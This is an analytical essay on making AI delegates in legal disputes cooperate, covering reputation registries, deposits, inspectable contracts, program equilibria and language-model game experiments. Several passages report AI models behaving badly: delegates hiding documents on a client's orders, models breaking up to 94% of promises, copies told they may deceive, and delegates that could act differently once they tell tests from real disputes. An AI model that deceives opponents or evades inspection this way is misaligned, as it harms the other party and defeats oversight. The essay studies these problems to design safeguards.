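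A gentler rule would punish newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected. But players sometimes defect by mistake, and in a large market this happens in almost every round, so the rule would still punish newcomers nearly always. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues. Over a whole career, the loss is roughly half of what a player earns in one cooperative round. That is trivial for a delegate that handles thousands of disputes under one name, but substantial if opponents treat the delegate as a newcomer after every update.

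The dues would also fall on the client rather than on the delegate building a reputation. A young lawyer can accept low pay while she builds hers, but when an established delegate cheats a new one, the new delegate's client gets the poor award. The company behind the new delegate would have to compensate its first clients to attract any.

Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would shut out poor but honest players. A deposit that players lose if they cheat would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide who cheated. They preferred to give each person one permanent identifier per market. An intermediary would check who the applicant is and sign the identifier without seeing it, much as one can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The person would stay anonymous but couldn't come back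 under a second trusted name. For AI delegates, the intermediary would have to check the identity of the person or company responsible, because the software can be copied without limit.

### Registries and signed credentials

In their framework for delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose several ways to build a reputation but test none of them. One is a permanent ledger of every task's outcome, though they point out that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A delegate for disputes could do this by favouring clients with nothing to hide. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest signed credentials, in which others vouch for particular skills. The restaurant owner would learn more from forty signatures by opponents in construction disputes than from an overall score. Their framework also allows reputation to depend on how an agent works, including how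 clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules.

Agents with poor or short records would face closer oversight and limits on transaction size. These restrictions are a mild form of dues, though according to Friedman and Resnick's analysis, starting slowly at low stakes wastes more than dues that established players collect.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a competitor can file false complaints, and that an agent may lose its reputation by faithfully carrying out a client's malicious orders. They want audits to separate the agent's failures from the client's. In a dispute, this would mean examining instructions that the client has good reason to keep private.

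ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, has operated since January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). The registry gives each agent an identifier and lets others post feedback about it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registry's records from three blockchains up to mid-May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
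|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

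Where reviewers seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, one perfect score was enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90. Owners are not allowed to review their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers also entered different kinds of numbers in the same field, so a score out of 100 could appear beside a revenue figure in the thousands.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because strangers may have used the same source, such as a currency exchange. Even without the flags, most reviewers on Base were probably not customers, because only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there accept. The median agent whose payments the researchers could trace on Base had received $0.70, so few owners had a business worth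 protecting. These data come from the registry's first months and show how easily people can fake reputations in an open system, more than how such a system would work among serious users.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or a completed task, using medians instead of averages, and capping the influence of reviewers who share a funder. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much trust honest agents place in a whole cluster of identities, so that the cluster gains nothing by adding fake members.

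A registry of dispute delegates should accept reviews from opponents, who are best placed to judge a delegate's openness. Opponents don't pay the delegate, so the registry could not rely on proof of payment and would need some other proof that the two sides had really faced each other, such as a court's case number signed by both. It would also need a rule for transferred identifiers. ERC-8004 allows transfers, so a buyer could acquire a good record and use it up by behaving badly, as some buyers of firm names do in the models described earlier.

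### Deposits and companies run by AI

A good record attracts bigger cases, which make betrayal more profitable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or cheat once and start again with a damaged or new identity. Suppose it handles $100,000 of business in a month, earns a 5% fee, and could take 20% by cheating. It would make $5,000 that month, before costs, if it stayed honest. If it cheated, it would make $20,000, minus perhaps $1,000 to set up a new identity, which is $14,000 more than it would make honestly.

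A deposit of $14,000, forfeited after a betrayal, would cancel that gain. The deposit could be smaller if the agent also expected to lose substantial future business. But it has to grow with the agent's success, and it ties up money that honest agents could use elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues note that a deposit can therefore make honest work less attractive too.

Someone also has to establish that the agent cheated before it forfeits its deposit. In the procedure Tomašev and colleagues describe, a dissatisfied party posts a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their money. The panel would find it as hard as a judge would to establish that an email is missing, so deposits are better at deterring an agent from running off with a payment or breaking a recorded promise than from hiding documents.

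Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new legal entity owned by humans and run by AI systems, which could hold both a deposit and a reputation. It could own money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate, and opponents could attach a record to that certificate however many copies or models worked behind it. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps will come to behave like single agents with stable goals, because those that give control to AI systems with other goals will squander their resources and fail.

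That prediction is untested, and the failures could harm whoever was dealing with the A-corp at the time. An owner might also let a poorly funded A-corp cheat, then abandon it and set up another. Since the law would require identifiable human owners, a registry could prevent this by carrying the old A-corp's record over to the owner's next one.

### The developer as a very large law firm

A developer with millions of users has the independence that Gilson and Mnookin wanted for lawyers, because no ordinary client can put pressure on it by leaving. It also has more to lose than any one client can offer. If its delegates handle a million disputes a year at a premium of $1 each, and a betrayal has a 20% chance of becoming known and destroying that premium, the betrayal costs the developer an expected $200,000 in one year's income. That is ten times what a client gains by hiding documents in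 a $100,000 case.

But the client doesn't need to bribe the developer, because it can write the instruction itself. The developer's bond protects the other side only if the developer has trained its models to refuse such instructions. It has a reason to do that, even if it loses some business, when opponents blame it for what its models do on a client's orders. If they blame only the client, the developer loses nothing, and a client with one dispute has little reputation to lose. Opponents who can't tell a bad model from a bad client may therefore do well to hold the developer responsible for both.

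A developer's name predicts how its models bargain better for some developers than for others. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buyer's share of the gains was between 37.9% and 41.9% for all three OpenAI models, even though they differed in capability. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it ranged from 52.7% to 91.4%. Experience with one model would therefore have predicted the developer's other models fairly well for OpenAI but poorly for Qwen. Even if a developer's models divide money consistently, they may not be consistent about disclosure.

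Copies of a model resemble each other far more than partners in a law firm do. When one lawyer lies, her partners can plausibly say that they would not have. But if an update causes a model to leave out a relevant document in one case in a thousand, a million disputes will contain about a thousand omissions, and opponents who discover a few of them have good reason to distrust every copy. This should make the developer careful about releasing updates. It also means that one discovery could lead opponents to send gladiators in thousands of unrelated disputes on the same day, including many in which the delegate had done nothing wrong.

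### One developer on both sides

One developer's model might well represent both sides of a dispute, which a law firm normally can't do in a lawsuit. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already represent people against companies, such as Pine AI, which handles billing disputes by phone. If the company it calls uses a delegate built on the same model, the model's developer will be serving both sides.

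This could make cooperation easier. Two copies of a model are likely to have similar ideas of what counts as a fair objection, so they should have fewer feuds like Carr and Dunn's. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models, except GPT-4o-mini, generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series. They may have understood each other better, or they may have been equally quick to concede, and the deal rate doesn't show which.

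The developer has a conflict of interest. It probably doesn't care whether the contractor or the owner wins, but it may care about keeping a company that brings it 10,000 disputes a year and whose opponents mostly bring one each. It could therefore tilt its models slightly towards large customers. A tilt could also arise without anyone intending it. If OpenAI's models left buyers with about 40% of the gains when they acted for both sides, sellers would do better in every such deal.

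A developer that served both sides would also have both files on its computers. It could then check whether the contractor's delegate had the engineer's email and left it out, which no opposing lawyer can do. This check would greatly raise the chance of exposing a betrayal, but it would breach the contractor's confidence unless both clients had agreed to it beforehand.

The two delegates may also make the same mistake. Suppose their shared model wrongly treats emails between engineers as legally protected from disclosure. The contractor's delegate withholds the email in good faith, the owner's delegate accepts the explanation, and both report that the other side behaved well. A delegate built on another model might have objected. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when a whole market relies on a few models, one flaw can cause failures across it. A registry should therefore give less weight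 to a good review that one copy of a model gives another.

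## Commitments the other side can inspect

A registry can show the restaurant owner how the contractor's delegate behaved in earlier disputes. If he could also read the contractor's instructions to the delegate, he could better predict what it will do in this dispute. Economists have argued since at least Schelling in 1960 that a party can gain by hiring someone under binding orders that the other side can see.

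### Contracts the other side can see

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players hire delegates under contracts everyone can read, those contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium free of empty threats. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither side can do better without the other doing worse, as is true of mutual disclosure in the litigation game.

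The contract changes what the representative gains from each move. Suppose Able promises his lawyer $5 if both clients end with $50, $2 if both end with $35, and nothing otherwise. She earns the most by making the same move as Baker's lawyer. If Baker signs a contract that rewards hiding, Able's lawyer reads it and hides too, so Baker gets $35. If Baker signs the same contract as Able, both lawyers earn the most by disclosing, and each client gets $50 before fees.

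This simple contract doesn't achieve the full result, because both lawyers could still hide if each expected the other to. But a lawyer who thinks the other has more than a 2/7 chance (about 29%) of disclosing does better on average by disclosing too, and the two can talk first.

The contract also depends on being able to tell from the game's results how each side behaved. A final score of $70 to $15 shows who hid something, so Able can reward conduct by rewarding results. In a real lawsuit, a large award may mean only that the winner had a good case.

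### Contracts the other side cannot see

Suppose Able shows Baker this contract, then secretly signs another that pays his lawyer for hiding. Baker's lawyer doesn't know about the second contract, so she discloses, and Able gets $70. Baker can do the same to him. Each gains $20 by secretly rewarding hiding, whatever the other does, so both do it and are back at $35 each.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) established the general result that a game played through agents with secret contracts has the same equilibrium outcomes as the game without agents, as summarised in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002). The litigation game has only one equilibrium outcome, in which both sides hide, so secret contracts can't improve on it.

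The result assumes that everyone knows some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting her to work hard, and that the client and agent value income and effort in the same way. Katz notes that these assumptions typically fail. When they do, a term that a client adopts only to motivate an agent or share risk with her may also commit her. For example, if lawyers in a town usually work for a fixed fee, an opponent can guess that they won't do much unpaid work to obstruct a case, even without seeing their contracts.

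Gilson and Mnookin's cooperator also falls outside these conditions, because she cares about future premiums that her client will never share. The other side needs to know her reputation but not her fee. An AI delegate that only follows its instructions has no such interest, so secret instructions are a more serious problem for it than secret fees are for lawyers.

Koçkesen and Ok found another exception that applies when the other side can see that someone has hired an agent but can't see the terms. In their example, one player proposes either to keep $5 and give the other $1, or to keep $1 and give the other $5. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. If she could publicly hire an agent who earned a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5, the proposer would offer $5.

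Even if the contract is secret, the proposer may wonder why the responder would pay an agent to accept $1 when she could have accepted it herself for free. He should offer $1 only if he thinks the agent is at least 20% likely to accept. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer who thinks this through will offer $5, provided that hiring the agent costs the responder less than $4 in total.

This doesn't help Able and Baker. The secret contract helps the responder in the ultimatum game reach a second equilibrium that is better for her, but the litigation game has no second equilibrium. The agent in the example is also valuable for being tough, not for being cooperative.

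Real people may not reason like Koçkesen and Ok's proposer. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that responders in a laboratory ultimatum game got a smaller share when they used an agent whose contract was hidden. Proposers seem to have thought the agent more willing to accept a bad offer. A client whose AI delegate is secretly tough could lose out in the same way if opponents assume that such systems give in easily.

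A public contract isn't a credible commitment if the client and agent can change it at will. Once the $1 offer has arrived, the responder and her agent can both gain by dropping the contract and accepting. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that the proposer foresees this, so a contract that the parties can renegotiate without friction doesn't commit them. In some games the commitment survives if the client can't see what the opponent did, because the client then can't tell whether a change the agent proposes is a good idea. A client who follows every message to an AI delegate, and can rewrite its instructions between messages, no longer has the uncertainty that protected the commitment.

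### Representatives who respond to each other

Able's lawyer in the first example had to read Baker's contract and work out what Baker's lawyer would do. A client can instead hire someone whose conduct depends directly on whom the other side has hired. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, illustrates this with a divorce. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else, while a tough lawyer always fights. The lawyers know each other's type, and either spouse may go without a lawyer. With the payoffs of the litigation game and negligible fees, Able gets the following:

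| Able's choice | Baker has a flexible lawyer | Baker has a tough lawyer | Baker has no lawyer and discloses | Baker has no lawyer and hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | $50 | $35 | $70 | $35 |
| Tough lawyer | $35 | $35 | $70 | $35 |
| No lawyer, discloses | $15 | $15 | $50 | $15 |
| No lawyer, hides | $35 | $35 | $70 | $35 |

Choosing the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better. The result is the same as in the pre-litigation game, but here the lawyer adjusts, so no client has to switch lawyers.

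Such commitments have to depend on the other side's commitment, not on its final move. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's.

With suitable commitments, the two sides can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the litigation game, these outcomes include $50 each, but also a lottery that gives Able about $58.57 on average and Baker only $35. Conditional commitments therefore make cooperation possible but don't guarantee that it is fair. Sellers can also use such commitments against customers. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none gains by undercutting the others, and they can all charge the monopoly price.

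### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each side submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own program.

The simplest cooperative program discloses if the opponent's code is identical to its own and hides otherwise. If Able and Baker both submit it, each gets $50. If Baker submits anything else, Able's program hides, and Baker can get at most $35. Neither client needs a reputation or a second dispute, but each needs to be sure that the program they read is the one that will run.

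The trouble is that the programs must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant difference, perhaps in a comment that the computer ignores, makes them defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

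Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a given statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both FairBots disclose". If a proof of it existed, each program would find that the other discloses, and would disclose too. The system can therefore prove from the two programs' code that the statement is true if provable, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that both disclose. The argument doesn't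 require the two programs to share a programming language or even a formal system.

FairBot also discloses to a program that discloses to everyone, even though it could hide and take $70. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect that money. PrudentBot discloses only if it can prove that its opponent will disclose to it and would hide from a program that always hides. It discloses to copies of itself and to FairBot.

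A real program can't search for proofs forever. The 2016 paper extends the argument to programs with a limit on proof length, and two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked results of this kind by computer. It also settles what happens when a program that hides unless it can prove the opponent will disclose meets one that discloses unless it can prove the opponent will hide. Swapping the words "disclose" and "hide" turns either program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the opposite claim. The two must therefore make opposite moves. Nobody can exploit the first program, so it hides and the second discloses. In the litigation game, the client whose program discloses gets $15 and the other gets $70. People who write such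 programs may not foresee results like this. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives several examples of programs that cooperate when one would expect them to fight, and the reverse, even though each can see all of the other's code.

Simulation is easier than proof, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally (here, by disclosing) with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average. The last program discloses without simulating anything, and each earlier one copies the move of the one after it, so two such programs always disclose to each other. The program works like tit-for-tat, but within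 a single game.

The 5% costs little, because an opponent that always hides gets $70 one time in 20 and $35 otherwise, an average of $36.75, well below the $50 from cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the simulating program also cooperates with one that looks for proofs, so the two sides don't have to agree on a method beforehand. Disputes among three parties are harder because each simulation must consider two opponents, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. At 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number keeps growing.

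### Making a failed negotiation cheaper

Two clients who cannot agree on how their representatives should bargain may still agree to limit the damage if bargaining fails. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement. The clients jointly change their representatives' instructions so that neither client does worse, and at least one may do better, however the representatives would otherwise have behaved.

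Suppose Able's and Baker's delegates each choose whether to yield or insist in a dispute over $100. If both insist, the case goes to trial, which uses up $60.

| | Baker's delegate yields | Baker's delegate insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Able's delegate yields** | Able 50, Baker 50 | Able 40, Baker 60 |
| **Able's delegate insists** | Able 60, Baker 40 | Able 20, Baker 20 |

Each delegate wants to insist if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will insist, so nobody can predict the outcome. The clients agree that if both delegates insist, a cheap arbitrator will decide and each client will get $45. They also tell the delegates to keep bargaining as if deadlock still left each side with $20. Each client is then $25 better off if both delegates insist, and the other three outcomes stay the same.

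The pretence is essential because, if the delegates took the $45 into account, each would do better by insisting, no matter what the other did. Every negotiation would then end in deadlock at $45 each, and a client who would otherwise have got $50 or $60 would be worse off.

This method is attractive because the clients don't have to predict the bargaining. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts it with choosing whether to give two people $5 each or let them play Chicken, a game with the same structure as this table. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement needs only the assumption that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states such an assumption formally for games in which no move is always worse than another.

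It is a strong assumption for language models, whose behavior can change with the wording of a prompt. A client would also gain by secretly telling its delegate about the $45 while the other side's delegate kept pretending, because the informed delegate could safely insist. The clients therefore need a way to check each other's instructions.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the agreement into programs. Each side's program first computes what its ordinary strategy would do. If the result would be wasteful and the other program has a matching provision, both switch to an outcome that is at least as good for each side. In the example, the programs would predict that both delegates were going to insist, and would go straight to the arbitrator instead.

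### How well language models fit these models

A client's written instructions to a language model resemble a program, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests treating them as one. The owner and the contractor can read "disclose every document about the ventilation" equally easily. But FairBot would need to prove what the model interpreting that sentence will do in a dispute, and nobody can prove this from the model's billions of parameters.

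The owner could instead test the model by running a copy in practice disputes. This resembles Oesterheld's simulation, but it works only if the model can't tell a practice dispute from a real one. Duclaux and colleagues make this point about any representative that opponents judge by tests, because it can safely behave differently on every input outside the test set.

The contractor could also show one set of instructions and use another. Duclaux and colleagues define an undetectable deviation as a change of program that produces any move the player wants without changing what the other side sees. They prove that, in equilibria where nobody randomises, if both sides can always make such changes, the game's outcomes are the same as if nobody could inspect anything. In the litigation game, both sides then go back to hiding.

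Imperfect inspection can still help. Suppose the owner's delegate catches the contractor swapping instructions with probability *q*, and hides when it does. The contractor gets $35 if caught and $70 if not, so swapping pays only if 70 − 35*q* exceeds the $50 it would get without swapping. To deter swapping, the owner's side therefore has to catch at least 4/7 of swaps, or about 57%. In Duclaux and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable, and more of it survived when successful programs multiplied.

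A neutral host that runs both delegates could do better than 57%, because it would have records showing that the owner read the right instructions. But it can't confirm that the model will follow them.

### Language models that write and read strategies

A language model can write a short program to make its moves, so that the other side can inspect the program instead of the model's parameters. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether models can write such programs and understand an opponent's.

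For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model read the code of one strategy and predicted whether that strategy would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, o4-mini was still right 84.2% of the time. Most other models did much better when they reasoned step by step. For example, Mistral Small rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

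These models are old, and newer ones can probably read such code better. The test was also easier than inspecting a hostile delegate. Nobody had written the strategies to fool a reader, and a program that cooperated for ten rounds and then defected would have counted as cooperative.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. Before writing its next program, a copy could see its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read each other's code during play. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and allowed a third group to deceive.

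All three types scored best against the copies that had to play fair. Those copies lost a moderate number of points to the other two types, and the deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. By then the models were adapting between matches, and a GPT-4o judge found only 9.9% of the later programs unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

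Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the fair or the deceptive type could take over the population. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain score-maximisers always took over. So visible code did not guarantee cooperation. The cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may have come more from repeated play than from visible code, because the models soon settled on simple rules like tit-for-tat that work without reading any code.

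### Contracts that delegates negotiate themselves

AI delegates can also write a contract with each other and have software enforce it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game. Two players cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. Each also has two green chips, for the start and goal squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns five.

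In the main version, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's steps and later break the promise. Each of six models played 80 boards against a copy of itself. Both players could finish alone on 20 boards, neither could on another 20, and only the red player could on the other 40.

Without contracts, both players finished in 60% of games. The models broke an average of 32% of their promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small Qwen-3-30B. They broke some of these promises because they lacked the chips to keep them, not out of bad faith. On the boards where only red could finish alone, no model found a deal that left both players better off than if they had played alone.

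Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, the contract listed who would pay for which square, and software transferred the chip automatically. A player who had agreed to pay but had run out of chips lost all their points. In another version, the players kept only the transcript of their negotiation, and a judge model decided at each step whether the agreement applied.

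| Both players finished, on boards where neither could finish alone | Share of games |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract as a list, enforced by software | 79% |
| Contract as a conversation, interpreted by a judge model | 46% |

The conversational contracts did worse than no contract at all. Like the lists, they covered about 2.6 squares a game, but the players needed four and so still had to make further deals. Players with conversational contracts proposed about half as many deals. When they turned one down, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the lists. The models seem to have treated vague agreements as if they settled more than they did.

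Across all boards, the enforced lists raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only red could finish alone, blue's average score rose by 68%, while red's didn't change significantly. A stronger party might therefore see little reason to sign.

A third kind of contract let players trade points for finishing, which should have let blue give red points in return for its help. These deals were often lopsided. On boards where only red could finish alone, only one player received points from the other in 39% of cases. When red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it gained an average of 7.4 points from a deal.

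The results come from identical copies of a model playing a simple game, and most models played each board only once under each kind of contract. The software also had access to every move, so it could always verify a broken promise. An agreement to pay for the third square is more like a cap on depositions than a promise to disclose everything material, because compliance is easy to check. Contracts between delegates should therefore help most with timetables, payments and limits on the number of requests.

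### What openness costs

If Baker can see that Able's delegate will disclose no matter what she does, she will hide. Able can avoid this by making cooperation conditional, as FairBot does, and by making the condition as visible as the promise to cooperate. Publishing only the promise would encourage opponents to exploit it.

Conditional cooperation doesn't protect a client's secrets. If the contractor's instructions say "do not mention the engineer's email", publishing them reveals that the email exists. The instructions may also state the most the contractor would pay to settle, and in Liu's test, revealing such a limit eliminated the client's gains. Revealing even a client's preferences can hurt the client. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who would trade ten oranges for one apple but does better by seeming less keen and giving only five.

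A client could publish the rules that its delegate will follow and keep its facts and limits private. A rule such as "Disclose every document about the ventilation if the other side does the same" doesn't reveal what the documents contain. But the client's private instructions could also tell the delegate to hide something, and the other side couldn't detect that the delegate had broken the published rules. To prevent this, the published rules would have to override the private instructions, and a neutral host would have to check that they did.

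An opponent who can run a copy of the delegate with its private instructions can find the client's limit even if the published instructions omit it. Suppose the owner will accept $40 of the $100. The contractor can offer the copy less and less until it refuses, and then offer the real delegate $40. The same access that lets an opponent confirm that a delegate will disclose therefore also lets it find out how little the client would accept. The host could reduce this problem by running the simulations itself and reporting only whether each delegate would disclose.

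## How AI agents behave in repeated games and under reputation systems

If the restaurant owner can't inspect the contractor's delegate, he has to judge it by its record and hope it has enough future business to protect. In theory, a record and enough future business can keep both sides disclosing. Several experiments have tested parts of this theory on language models, though none involved a lawsuit.

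### Six models, four games and four remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four games in which players do worse if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model played every other, with instructions to maximise its own points.

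In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got 0. In the public goods game, three players chose whether to pay into a pot that grew by half and was then split equally. In the trust game, an investor chose whether to hand over money without knowing if the other player would share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each player named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both players received that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number received that number plus 2, and the other player received the lower number minus 2.

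The newer models nearly always defected when they played only once. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Defecting earns a player the most points in a single round, so these results don't mean that the models are hostile. But they suggest that a delegate told only to get the best result would leave out the engineer's email in a one-off dispute.

Tewolde and colleagues then tried four remedies:

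- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Each player met a random new partner every round. In the shorter version, it saw what had happened in the partner's last three rounds. In the longer version, it also saw the records of the partner's earlier opponents, and of their opponents.
- **Mediators.** The players proposed and voted on a program that would move for anyone who signed up to it. A good one cooperates if everyone signs up and otherwise defects for those who did.
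- **Contracts.** The players proposed and voted on payments between them that depended on their moves. The payments took effect only if everyone accepted.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, shorter history | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
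| Reputation, longer history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediators | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

These percentages, calculated from average payoffs, show how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this equals the share of cooperative moves. For example, a cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the player's payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 point plus the share of cooperative moves. With repetition and reputation, later rounds count for less because they were less likely to happen.

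### What happens when partners change every round

The reputation games most closely resemble the situation of a lawyer with many opponents, and the models did badly in them. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% with a fixed partner to 41% with changing ones, although the chance of another round was the same. That chance was high enough for permanent retaliation to deter defection, which by the formula used for the litigation game requires at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%.

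The models cooperated slightly less when they had the longer history. In theory, it should have helped, because a player needs it to tell a cheat from someone who defected only to punish a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly.

The models also responded to records in a way that would undermine a reputation bond. They punished defection strongly, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Partners lacked a record only in the first round, before anyone had been cheated, so being cheated in later rounds may explain part of the difference. Still, a delegate has little reason to build a good record if opponents trust it no more than a newcomer.

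The models' written reasoning suggests a possible cause. When partners changed, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other player intended. The models occasionally cited returning a favour when partners were fixed, but not when they changed. A few defectors can also do more damage when partners change, because everyone eventually meets them and becomes warier of other players.

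With the shorter history, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54% to 32% when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. In theory, the higher chance should have made cooperation more attractive. Each combination ran only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models don't seem to have been calculating the value of their future reputations as Gilson and Mnookin's lawyer would.

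The gap between fixed and changing partners resembles the pattern in Philadelphia, where lawyers who met repeatedly settled cases faster than strangers did. But the models saw only three rounds of each partner's moves, without the reasons for them. A registry that recorded why a delegate had defected might give the models more information to base their decisions on.

### What happens when users can switch models

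Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more points. The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a remedy, the models that sometimes cooperated died out and the average gain fell to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average gain rose to at least 99%.

In the simulation of user choice, a model that defects does worse and loses users when it has a fixed partner or enforceable terms. This gives some reason to hope that clients will choose cooperative delegates. But the researchers couldn't run the simulation for changing partners, the case that most resembles a market for lawyers, because a model's score then depends on a whole sequence of opponents.

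Mediators and contracts did best, but like the contracts in Wyse and colleagues' board game, they relied on software with access to every move. In the kitchen dispute, the contractor could be paid for disclosing even if it had left out the engineer's email, and a mediator could hand over the email only if it had received it.

These two remedies also depended on how capable the models were. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to sign up to a good mediator, even when it was in their interest. However, one well-designed proposal was usually enough for everyone, since all the players could vote for it. Two clients with weak delegates might therefore do better with a standard agreement written by someone else.

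### Agents that can drop a bad partner

An earlier experiment got much better results from reputation. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, put 20 agents running GPT-4o mini into a simulated community. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected. Agents could also gossip about each other.

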